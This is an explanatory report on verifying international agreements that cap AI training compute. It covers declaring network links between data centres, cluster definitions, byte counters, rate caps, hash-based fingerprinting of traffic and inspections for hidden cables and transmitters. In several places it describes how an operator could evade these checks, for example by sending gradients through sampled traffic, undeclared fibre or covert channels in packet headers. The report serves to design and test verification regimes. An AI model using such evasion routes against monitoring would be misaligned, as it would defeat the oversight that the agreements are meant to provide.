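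The dates of change matter because the equipment can change much faster than the register. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, included a 54-day period on 16,384 GPUs (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A company could add the modules the day after one 90-day update, train for 54 days and remove them before the next. The draft treaty already requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moves an AI chip, and a similar rule could cover transmission equipment at the boundary.

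### Who else holds a record

Telecoms companies and their customers divide up the optical fibre and the equipment in several ways, and the division largely determines what an outsider knows about a link.

If the operator owns the fibre, it controls the capacity and may be the only party that knows what it is. Outside records, such as permits from road authorities, agreements with landowners and the contractor's drawings, mostly concern the digging. They can show where a cable runs and perhaps how many fibres it holds, but not what the operator has plugged into it.

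Many operators instead buy a long-term right, called an indefeasible right of use (IRU), to use particular fibres in someone else's cable, often for 20 years or so. The cable's owner keeps the title and repairs breaks, so it has to know which fibres the customer uses, where they start and end, and what route they take. The customer supplies the transmission equipment, so the owner may not know how much capacity is lit. The same applies under a shorter lease of dark fibre.

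A leased wavelength leaves the best outside record because the carrier runs the equipment and knows the two end points, the rate it sold and the date of every upgrade. The customer may not know the route, and the carrier may move the signal to another path when a cable breaks. Lumen's 400-gigabit network alone covers more than 78,000 route miles, so there can be many possible paths. If an agreement required accurate routes for leased wavelengths, the carriers would have to supply them.

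With ordinary internet service, the operator can name only one fixed end point, the provider's router. The provider records the contracted rate and usually the volume of traffic. The verifier would learn from the declaration how much data the site can exchange with the rest of the world, but not which sites it exchanges data with. Two campuses could each truthfully declare an internet connection and use the two connections as a link between them.

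If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider has a further record of the links. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already log how their GPUs are networked and how much bandwidth they use, for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. Each provider's logs cover only its own systems, though, and no provider logs the chips on a company's own premises. Microsoft and Google are themselves cloud providers, so when either trains its own models in its own cloud, the provider's record is just another statement by the operator.

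### Clusters defined by their networking

Three American texts, one of them a private draft, use bandwidth to define a computing cluster. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. The order's provisional definition (Federal Register, 2023) covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" if "data center networking" faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through a chain of other machines, and if their "theoretical maximum" was $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

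Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The order didn't specify which format to use. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the faster one, in which case it takes about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold. A company with 200,000 H100s could have put 50,000 on each of four campuses without having to report any of the campuses, however much fibre connected them. Even a company that had to report a cluster didn't have to list its links.

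In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rule raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and kept the computing threshold at $10^{20}$, but specified that this was "without sparsity", which excludes a shortcut that chip makers use to double their headline speeds. It also dropped the wording about a single data centre. The four campuses might therefore have counted as one cluster, but only if the fibre between them was "data center networking". The rule's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase, and an earlier summary in the same notice has only "networking".

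Neither American government text specifies whether its bandwidth figure applies to each connection or to all connections combined. If the figures apply to each connection, a cluster built with 200-gigabit ports would have met the order's definition but not the proposed rule's. The rule would have required companies to give notice every quarter of clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and then to answer questions within 30 days. It listed training, model weights and safety tests as topics for those questions. BIS could have added questions about links, but the rule didn't require it to.

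The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues covers much smaller clusters. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidths between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the operator has networked them to work together. The smallest example in the draft is three eight-GPU servers in the same building.

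Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule, but low enough to make it hard to split a training run among small sets of chips. Average broadband speeds are far below that threshold. Rahman gives the American averages in April 2026 as 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, and the Chinese figures as 207 and 47. But the threshold may not make splitting a training run hard, because training methods that synchronise rarely can run on connections far slower than 25 gigabits per second.

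The definitions give different answers in the following cases, assuming that the order and the rule count 8-bit operations and that each campus is a single data centre:

| Chips | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule | 2025 treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 H100s in one data centre with 400-gigabit networking | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Four campuses with 50,000 H100s each, joined at 51.2 Tbit/s | Not covered | Covered if the fibre is "data center networking" | Covered as one cluster |
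| The same campuses, joined at 200 Gbit/s | Not covered | Not covered | Covered as one cluster |
| Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 20 homes with 16 H100s each, on average American broadband | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if they work together |

The draft covers the 20 homes only through its last condition, which depends on what the chips are doing. An inspector can measure bandwidth with the chips switched off, but to apply this condition she would have to observe them working together or find other evidence that the operator had connected them for a joint job.

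### Which links to declare

None of the three bandwidth figures would work well as the trigger for declaring a link. Google DeepMind's run across four American regions used 2 to 5 gigabits per second, well under the lowest of them. A threshold for lit capacity would also give the company in the earlier example a reason to keep its fibre mostly dark. With one 200-gigabit module at each end, the fibre pair would be exempt from a 300-gigabit rule, but the company could raise its capacity to 51.2 terabits without digging a new trench.

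The amount of computing at a site is a better trigger for declaring links. Above some number of chips, the operator would declare every fibre that leaves the boundary, lit or dark, and every radio and satellite connection, with no minimum data rate. Rahman similarly recommends thresholds for a cluster's computing power and memory, and thinks limits on bandwidth are too easy to evade. Treating two campuses as one site can require much more bandwidth. A slow link might not be enough to merge them, but the verifier would still know it exists.

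The objection that this creates too much paperwork seems weak for a large campus. The operator could list cables instead of individual fibres, even in a place like New Albany with 200,000 fibres on a path, and could put the lines for alarms and lifts into one entry with their combined data rate. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, all of them with ample resources. The objection seems stronger for a university department with three GPU servers, which would fall under the treaty draft and probably shares a network with the rest of the university. For sites of that size, it may be worth asking only for the total network capacity out of the room.

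### The cost of disclosing routes

BIS called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive", even though it hadn't asked for any cable routes. A route map shows saboteurs where to dig and spies where to attach a tap. It may also expose other organisations' cables, since banks, hospitals and armed forces often lease fibres in the same ducts. A competitor could use a list of new leases, with their dates and capacities, to learn where the company will build next, perhaps a year or more before the building is visible. Some of this information is already public. Meta has said how deep its trenches in New Albany are and which business park they run under, but it chose what to publish, and those details are much less sensitive than the locations of splice points.

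American law would have protected the reports to BIS from publication, unless the president found that secrecy was against the interests of national defence. That protection helps against competitors but not against a foreign verifier, who is the intended reader of a treaty declaration. The treaty draft is fairly explicit about her government's interest in the map. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips in declared facilities is that other countries could disable them more easily if the owner broke the agreement. A state that signed would be giving its rivals a list of targets, and precise cable routes would make the list more useful.

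States have accepted something similar before. The START treaty included a classified agreement under which the two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, which were also potential targets. Declaring the links between AI sites would be a little harder, because governments own the missile bases they declare, while telecoms companies own much of the fibre. Those companies have other customers to protect and may have promised them confidentiality.

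An agreement could limit what the operator reveals by requiring it to declare end points and equipment openly but routes under seal. The operator would divide its map into segments and give the verifier a hash commitment for each, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the segment but would no longer match if the operator altered it. The operator would mix a random number into each segment before hashing so that the verifier couldn't test guesses against the fingerprints. During an inspection, she would choose a few segments for the operator to reveal, then check the maps against the fingerprints and the cables against the maps. The operator couldn't redraw a route after learning which segments she had chosen. It could still have left a cable off the map from the start, and a branch to a third site would stay hidden unless it lay on a segment she chose.

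## Monitoring traffic at the declared links

The verifier can use the operator's list of links to work out how much data could leave a site. To find out what does leave, she has to put her own equipment on the links. The simplest equipment counts bytes. A device that holds the data rate below a limit is more intrusive. A device that fingerprints everything the site sends is the most intrusive, because the operator must then keep the data and account for them months later.

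### Counting bytes

Routers already count the data passing through each port, but the operator controls the routers and could make them report false counts. On a fibre, the verifier can connect her own counter through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light. For links inside a data centre, nacicankaya favours splitters that divert only 5 or 10 per cent, so that the main signal stays strong enough.

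If the counter records the bytes crossing the link in each direction every second, it shows bursts that a monthly average would hide. The verifier can compare the totals with the purpose the operator declared. A link for copying finished models, for example, should carry little traffic on most days. If she has a counter at each end of a link between two campuses, the totals should agree, and a surplus at one end would suggest that a third site is adding data along the way. A third site that only received data wouldn't change the totals, but it also couldn't contribute gradients to a joint training run.

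Counting the bytes sent over a link keeps their content secret, and also the addresses unless the device reads them. The volume is itself sensitive, since it shows how busy a service is and when it gains or loses customers. It is also weak evidence of training, because a terabyte of video and a terabyte of gradients give the same count. The verifier could study the pattern of the traffic more closely, or limit its rate instead of trying to recognise training.

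### Capping the rate

Scher and Thiergart work out a data-rate cap for groups of 128 chips inside a data centre. Each group would connect to the rest of the site through equipment with a physical switch that sets the rate to either very low or ordinary, such as 400 gigabits per second. An inspector or a security camera could see the switch's position.

Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and took 6.2 seconds per training step. With 16 bits for each entry in the gradient, conventional training requires each group to send, and also to receive, about

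$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 1.05\ \text{Tbit/s}$$

Answering users requires far less bandwidth. At the speeds reported for Llama, 128 GPUs could process about 40,000 tokens of user input a second. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to number all 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the input totals 0.68 megabits per second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

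The gap narrows if the operator adapts its training. Scher and Thiergart assume that it could synchronise 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which would reduce the bandwidth needed to about 105 megabits per second. They call this adjustment rough. They set the cap about 100 times lower, at 1 megabit per second in each direction, to slow even an adapted run severely. They also consider an operator that spreads a model's layers over 128 groups instead of giving each group a full copy. Under the cap, such a run would process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Even with compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

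A cap that low would also obstruct ordinary work, since loading Llama into a group's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to the high rate occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A group could use each of these periods to exchange a gradient, but the exchanges would be about 28,000 of Llama's training steps apart, compared with 500 in experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. Allowing the high rate only for incoming data would prevent even these exchanges, and groups could still load models because loading doesn't require sending anything.

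The 1-megabit figure assumes that only bare token numbers cross the boundary. nacicankaya estimates that the same number of GPUs would produce about 400 times the cap if each token crossed with its normal packaging, so the operator would have to add the packaging outside the capped group. Scher and Thiergart offer their figure as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require advice from developers.

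A larger difficulty is that a cap suited to a group of chips is too loose for a campus, because user traffic grows with the number of chips and the size of a gradient doesn't. A campus of 200,000 chips contains about 1,560 groups of 128, so the same allowance per group gives the campus about 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, an uncompressed Llama gradient crosses the boundary in 69 minutes, and one compressed 100-fold crosses in 41 seconds. If the cap has to admit users' text in its ordinary packaging, about 600 gigabits per second, the uncompressed gradient crosses in 11 seconds. A cap around a whole campus therefore does little to keep gradients from crossing unless the operator also divides the campus internally. The verifier could set a much lower cap on a private link between two campuses, since users don't need it, but the operator could then send the gradients over its internet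 connection.

A cap reveals less than a counter. The verifier learns only that the rate stayed below the limit. She can learn this from the equipment without receiving data from the link, but she needs more physical access. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections, cameras and checks on the supply of networking equipment. They also suggest a metal enclosure around each group to block radio, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for a distributed run. They think the arrangement could be ready in under two years. An operator whose government leaves the agreement could undo it just by turning the switches back.

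### Fingerprinting the content

Hash commitments, which could seal an operator's route map, also work for traffic. A verifier who holds a hash, typically 256 bits, of what a site sent in March can ask for the data in September and tell whether the operator has substituted something else.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring design, the Secure Gateway Device, based on this property. Naci Cankaya, the first author, also wrote the nacicankaya research note on taps, so the design and its main cost estimate are not independent.

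Data from users usually arrive encrypted, and a gateway decrypts them before the internal network distributes them to the chips. The device sits just behind that gateway, at the edge of the site, where it can hash readable data. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys. Every link to the outside has to pass through such a device. A large site would probably need many of them, perhaps one for each block of several thousand chips.

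A packet consists of its contents and a header with addresses and other delivery information. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so the device overwrites them to stop an operator from hiding a message there. The new values have to be random, because a fixed rule would make them predictable and help hackers take over connections. To prevent either side from choosing the values, each side's machine commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The result is random as long as one side is honest. The device keeps a table of the original values so that it can deliver replies to the right user. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.

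It hashes only the contents, in groups of packets whose size the two sides have agreed on. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and the site sends two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to record this division to be able to reproduce the hash later. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work at each check. If a single hash covered a month's traffic, the verifier would have to recheck the entire month.

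The hashes travel to the verifier on their own fibre. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre, so the operator can recompute the hashes from its own records and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The verifier trusts the hashing chip but the operator doesn't, and the chip might signal to the verifier through the timing of the hashes. To prevent this, the operator runs a second device that forwards the hashes with its own timing, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't altered them.

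Because of this duplication, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Such trust is hard to establish, as Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon and is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A splitter, by contrast, can be two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

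### Challenging the operator later

The verifier can choose any stored hash and demand the data behind it. In Cankaya's draft, the operator feeds the data into an isolated set of at least three separate computer systems inside its own facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks that the data match the hash, reruns the computation that supposedly produced them, and looks for signs of a forbidden use. A result leaves the isolated set only if the systems agree. If they find no violation, the output can be just the hashes that the verifier challenged.

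She therefore learns whether the sampled data are what the operator claims, while the users' text, the code and the model's weights stay in the building. The rerun has to match the original exactly, but AI chips round numbers differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by logging those details, but his software for reproducing the rounding is still a proof of concept.

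If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it has failed the challenge. A rerun that produces a different output is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a false record or a technical fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, and that it would deter less if a cheat could blame every anomaly on a malfunction. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but he doesn't specify one.

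The verifier can keep the number of challenges small by choosing them at random. If a fraction $p$ of the operator's records are false, the chance that $k$ random challenges all miss them is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that she finds at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 per cent of the records are false:

$$P = 1-0.999^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

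This 96 per cent chance of detection is the same whatever the site's total traffic, which makes sampling attractive for very large sites. But if a site sends users 600 gigabits per second in records of equal size, 0.1 per cent of that traffic is 600 megabits per second, enough to send a 2-terabyte gradient every seven and a half hours. An operator that falsified a tenth as many records would face a 27 per cent chance of detection from 3,200 challenges, rising to 96 per cent over ten such rounds.

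Random sampling is much weaker against a single transfer. An operator that trains several models separately and combines them once at the end might send 2 terabytes of forbidden data in a year, out of about 2.4 million terabytes sent by the site. The 3,200 challenges would have roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting the transfer. The verifier could sample large files more heavily, using the labels that Cankaya would have the operator attach to its hashes, but the operator could label the transfer as thousands of ordinary answers. The formula also assumes that every false record fails the check when the verifier challenges it.

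### What remains untested

Cankaya and colleagues say that their design still needs testing. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. These precedents support the individual parts of the design, but they don't show that the parts would hold up between two governments that distrust each other, because a single party controls each of those devices.

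The design also assumes that the site has no other connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues leave checking this to physical monitoring, so an undeclared fibre would let traffic bypass the device. Even a monitored link would keep some hidden capacity, which they estimate at about 40 megabits per second in the worst case for 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 2-terabyte gradient would take more than four and a half days to send.

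Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also cautious about relying on taps alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, but they expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially.

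### The cost of taps and records

nacicankaya estimates that the parts for tapping the edge of a 200,000-GPU site would cost $885,000. The estimate allows for 60 terabits per second, which is 100 times the expected user traffic. One programmable chip can process 400 gigabits per second, so the site needs about 150 of them, at $5,000 each. It also needs about 300 optical modules, at $450 each:

$$150 \times \$5{,}000 + 300 \times \$450 = \$885{,}000$$

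xAI's Colossus 1, which has the same number of GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion according to Epoch AI, so the parts come to roughly 0.01 per cent of the site's cost. The figure leaves out the physical security needed to stop anyone from bypassing the taps. nacicankaya also had no data on real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre, and the factor of 100 is a safety margin that nobody has checked against measurements.

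The margin may be generous for a site that only answers users, but links between sites can easily exceed it. At nacicankaya's prices, the parts to monitor each 400 gigabits per second of capacity cost $5,900, so a single pair of fibres carrying 51.2 terabits per second would need about $755,000 in parts. Meta's connection between a pair of regions carries at least 16 petabits per second, and the parts for that would cost about $236 million. The parts for user traffic cost little because there is so little of it.

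Storing the data costs more than hashing it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would send up to 1,260 petabytes of text and packaging a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. For 200,000 GPUs, the drives would cost about 50 times as much as nacicankaya's taps, but still less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site. The data estimate is an upper bound, since it assumes very wasteful packaging and no compression. Cankaya and colleagues expect that better data management could reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

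### Foreign wiretaps

A government could object that it would be letting a rival wiretap its companies and citizens. The comparison is fair for the hardware. Cankaya's list of precedents includes taps for lawful interception, such as a product installed at about 100 American service providers. The Secure Gateway Device would also handle users' decrypted questions, on a chip that the verifier trusts but the operator doesn't.

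The standard reply to the fear that the verifier would read the traffic as it passes is that only hashes leave the site. She would receive no confidential data, not even in encrypted form, and the operator would see every bit she received. This is a good answer if each hash covers enough data. If a hash covered a single token in a standard template, she could hash all 200,000 possible tokens beforehand and look up which one matched.

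Longer messages are harder to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, which could try $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes in a month. If each token has only about 1,000 plausible values, a message of $n$ tokens has $1{,}000^n$ possible versions, and the chip would reach its one-month limit at about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets at a time. Neither measure would necessarily stop a verifier who already had a copy of a file from hashing it to check whether the site had sent it.

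The verifier can also infer how much traffic there is from the number of hashes. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, she learns almost everything a byte counter would have shown her. An operator that considers its traffic volume a trade secret would have to either reveal it or pad its traffic.

A more serious weakness is that the verifier's own computers have to process the plain data during a challenge. These computers are inside the operator's building, and any result has to match the other systems' results before it leaves. But the data can include customers' conversations and the model's weights, and Cankaya says that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A computer under the verifier's control could also leak data by failing on purpose, since each apparent fault sends her one bit. Cankaya proposes limiting how many faults the two sides tolerate before they investigate.

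The reply also leaves out the operator's duty to keep the data. A company that now deletes users' conversations immediately would have to store them for as long as the agreement required, perhaps for years. The rival government might never see them, but hackers, courts and the company's own government could try to obtain them. nacicankaya notes that many privacy-focused AI services protect their customers by keeping no logs. Their users would lose privacy under the hash-only design even if it worked perfectly.

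Finally, the operator depends on the device for the connection to its own chips. nacicankaya proposes splitters on both sides of the device so that the operator can compare what goes in with what comes out, in case the verifier uses it to alter traffic. This comparison wouldn't restore the connection if the device failed. nacicankaya estimates that a block of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day, so an outage at a site with 200,000 GPUs could cost nearly $80 million a day. Spare devices would reduce the risk of an outage from accidental failure. If the verifier shut them all down during a political crisis, the operator would have to bypass them, which would end the monitoring.

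### Links between two declared sites

Cankaya and colleagues count a company's own network as part of the outside world. If each campus has its own boundary, data sent from campus A to campus B therefore pass through the device at A, just as data sent to a customer would, and the operator must be able to explain them. Their general principle is that the verifier should be able to recompute all, or almost all, of the traffic leaving a site from what entered it and what was running there.

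Some traffic between campuses is easy to explain. A copy of a finished model should match a model that the operator has declared, and a user's question forwarded from A to B should match data that entered A earlier. The operator can truthfully explain a gradient only as the product of a training run. The island rule permits joint training, so the operator can declare the run, and the verifier then adds together the computing at both campuses and compares the total with the agreement's cap. If the operator instead claims that the gradient is something else, such as a backup, a challenge could expose the lie because the rerun would produce different data.

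Machine diagnostics are harder to explain, because rerunning a computation won't reproduce a chip's exact temperature during the original run. Cankaya suggests rigid formats, summaries and less frequent reports to limit how much diagnostic data leaves the site. It is unknown how much of a real site's outgoing traffic the verifier could recompute, and Cankaya asks readers that question.

With devices at both campuses, the verifier can also check the route between them. Packet contents shouldn't change on the way, so if both devices group the packets the same way, the hashes recorded when the data leave A should match those recorded when they reach B. Hashes that appear only at B would mean that something had entered the link.

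Keeping complete records is practical only on fairly slow links. A leased wavelength of 800 gigabits per second, in constant use, carries about 3,150 petabytes a year in each direction. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, the drives to store one direction would cost about €56 million. For a pair of fibres carrying 51.2 terabits per second each way, storing each day's data from both directions would take nearly €20 million worth of drives. Cankaya and colleagues allow 1,260 petabytes for a whole year, which Meta's 16 petabits per second would fill in ten and a half minutes.

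nacicankaya proposes sampling for the equally heavy traffic inside a data centre, and the same method might work here. A splitter goes on every fibre, and an optical switch connects one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. The operator can't predict which exchange the recorder will capture, and a small piece of a gradient is distinctive enough to check against the declared run. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic on 256 fibres, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, would cost about $25,000. It is still uncertain whether the diverted light would be strong enough to read at higher speeds without amplification.

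The alternative is to draw one boundary around both campuses, so that the fibre between them needs no taps. Cankaya expects that a boundary for training could be as large as the whole cluster. A shared boundary suits the fastest links, which carry too much data to record, while the island rule suits slower links, whose traffic the operator can store. An agreement could therefore base the data rate at which two campuses become one site partly on the cost of storing the traffic between them. But the verifier then has no taps to compare at the two ends, so she has to check all 1,000 kilometres of fibre for branches.

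## Finding links that were not declared

Taps like those in the design by Cankaya and colleagues record only the traffic that passes through them, so the verifier also has to look for links the operator didn't declare. At a declared site, the verifier can send inspectors to look for extra cables and antennas. If the site itself is undeclared, the verifier doesn't know which building to inspect and has to start with evidence from outside.

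Ansari says states can already inspect sites in person, but warns that inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Ansari also cites a proposed scale of assurance for AI audits. Its strictest level, which its designers don't yet consider feasible, includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware. A serious search for hidden links would need some of the same powers.

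### Following the cables into the building

Inspectors would do best to start at the outer wall, because far fewer cables cross it than there are ports inside. Even the 200,000 fibres on one of Meta's paths in New Albany would fit into about 29 of the largest cables on the market, which hold 6,912 fibres each. The inspectors would walk the basements, cable rooms and outer walls and match every duct and cable to a line on the operator's drawings. They could close empty ducts with numbered seals and check the seals on the next visit. The search might take a few days on a large campus, but nobody has yet tested one under an AI treaty.

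Searching the ground outside takes longer. Workers can trace a duct they have already found by pushing a flexible rod with a small transmitter through it while a colleague follows the signal on the surface. To look for undeclared ducts, they can pull ground-penetrating radar across the site. The radar detects changes in the soil down to a metre or two, and less in wet clay. The deepest of Meta's trenches in New Albany, at about 6 metres, are well beyond that range. Digging a narrow trench around the whole campus would expose every duct down to the trench's depth, but it would take weeks and the operator would understandably object.

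Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with undeclared rooms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists secret rooms at declared data centres among the places where a state might keep extra chips. It proposes using two nuclear inspection practices for AI: checking a plant against its declared design and searching for undeclared items. Baker and colleagues also want checks that data centres are not built with hidden rooms. These checks work best during construction, when the walls and trenches are still open. In a finished building, inspectors can only measure the rooms and compare the total with the outside dimensions.

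Once the verifier has the cables, she can count the fibres, usually by reading the number printed on the jacket. A clip-on detector then shows which fibres are lit. It bends each fibre slightly and senses the light that leaks out at the bend, which takes a few seconds per fibre. It will miss a link that is off during the check.

Inspectors have to follow the fibres to the equipment. The operator's own software can list every optical module in minutes, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors would have to check part of the list by hand. If the operator says that a port connects to the next rack, but the port holds a module made for 80 kilometres, the inspectors should ask the operator to explain it.

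Checking only a sample is much less useful here than it is for traffic records. Suppose 200,000 fibres leave a campus and the operator has misdescribed one pair. A verifier who tests 3,200 fibres at random has about a 3 per cent chance of testing either fibre in that pair. Sampling can show that the operator's list is mostly true, but she needs to know that it is complete. This is a good reason to check every cable at the wall and sample only what lies behind it.

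### Measuring a fibre by its echo

A count at the wall doesn't reveal where a fibre goes. For that, engineers use an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends short pulses of light into one end and times the faint light that comes back. Glass scatters a little light back along its whole length, connectors reflect more, and the signal drops away where the fibre ends. If an echo returns after time $t$, it came from a distance of

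$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2n}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light in a vacuum and $n$, about 1.47, is the factor by which glass slows it. The 2 is there because the light makes the trip both ways. An echo after 1 millisecond therefore comes from about 102 kilometres away.

The result is a graph of returning light against distance. If the operator has declared an 88-kilometre stretch and the fibre ends after 40, the graph shows it. The graph also shows branches, because a splitter that diverts a tenth of the light lowers the echo from everything beyond it by about 19 per cent, as the light passes through the splitter twice. A good splice lowers it by only a few per cent.

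The method is slow over long distances because little light returns. Over 100 kilometres of ordinary fibre, the outgoing pulse fades to about a hundredth of its strength, and the echo fades by the same factor on the way back. The instrument therefore has to average many thousands of pulses, which takes a few minutes. Amplifiers usually pass light in only one direction, so each stretch between them needs a separate measurement.

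The amplifier sites on the two-campus company's declared cable divide its 24 pairs of fibres into 13 stretches. Measuring every fibre in every stretch takes 624 measurements, or about 31 hours at three minutes each. If the verifier measures in both directions from every second site, she needs seven stops, so one team could do the whole route in about a week. Measuring the 200,000 fibres on a path in New Albany would take one instrument 10,000 hours, which is more than a year without a break.

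A verifier can measure a fibre while it carries traffic if she uses a wavelength that the transmission equipment leaves free and someone has fitted a coupler to let the light in. Telecoms companies already leave measuring instruments connected to detect breaks. She could do the same and compare each new measurement with the one from her first visit to spot later splices.

A reflectometer measures only the fibre it is connected to, so it can find a branch on a declared cable but not an undeclared cable in the next duct.

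### Antennas, lasers and satellite terminals

Some links are wireless. A long-distance microwave link needs a dish with a clear view of the next one, and a satellite terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so inspectors can find most of these by looking over the roofs, masts and grounds, probably within a day. They can also use a spectrum analyser, which shows the strength of radio signals at each frequency. But a dish sends most of its power in a narrow beam, so the analyser may detect little unless it is in or near the beam.

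Laser links use a narrow beam of infrared light that people can't see and a radio receiver can't detect. They work over a few kilometres in clear air. Each terminal needs a clear line of sight to the other, so inspectors would look for optical equipment at windows and on roofs and work out which buildings it faces.

Small radio devices are harder to find, because a mobile modem fits in a hand and a busy site is full of legitimate signals. A one-day survey also misses any transmitter that is off that day, so the verifier would want to leave receivers in place between visits. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the same institute as the treaty draft, goes further and proposes putting the chips in metal enclosures. An inspector can test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside it and measuring how much of the signal leaks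 out.

MIRI is fairly optimistic about the search as a whole. It assumes an operator that will exploit any gap but can't afford to be caught. Unlike a defender in ordinary computer security, who loses if one attack gets through, the verifier needs only one inspection to succeed and can keep adding more. MIRI expects that enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections could hold a guarded site's hidden connections to a few kilobits per second, with parts that cost less than 1 per cent of the monitored cluster. MIRI bases this on three weeks of research and is unsure whether even taking hardware apart would expose the best-hidden devices.

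Repeated inspections help most when they are independent. If each visit independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding an undeclared link, five visits have a 67 per cent chance of finding it and ten have an 89 per cent chance. But a team whose instruments can't detect that kind of link will miss it every time. The verifier would gain more by changing methods and inspectors between visits than by repeating the same inspection.

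### Sites missing from the list

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, counts a search for hidden sites as successful only if it leaves no site above the agreement's size threshold unknown. It argues that the search becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

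A search for undeclared links starts from an uncertain count of data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That roughly fourfold range is only a 70 per cent confidence interval, and it covers only buildings that someone has labelled as data centres. At the power per GPU of Meta's tents in New Albany, 10 megawatts would run about 5,600 GPUs. The treaty draft's threshold of 16 H100s would use about 29 kilowatts, some 350 times less.

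Large sites are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI uses to tell data centres from other buildings for its public catalogue. Baker and colleagues suggest also using infrared images, news reports, social media and the sales documents of companies that supply specialised parts. They expect inspectors to struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that states need this search only once, when the agreement begins, if the agreement also includes a reliable register of chips.

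Fibre can also help reveal a large hidden site, because the site still needs a connection, which people other than the operator usually help to build. The same evidence can reveal an extra link at a declared site.

Construction permits tend to be the earliest sign of a new cable, because a company generally has to apply for permission to dig up a public road, often months ahead. Files on permits and rights of way (permissions to run a cable across someone else's land) can't show a cable that a company pulls through a duct already in the ground, and they rarely cover digging on the company's own land. In the United States, these files are scattered among states, counties and cities, so searching them takes months.

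Carriers' lease and billing records are quicker to search if the carriers cooperate. The verifier can ask every carrier with cables near the campus which links end there, instead of asking the operator what links it has. If a bill shows a wavelength running from the campus to an unremarkable warehouse, she has a reason to visit the warehouse. The records leave out fibre that the operator owns, and the customer named on a bill may be a reseller.

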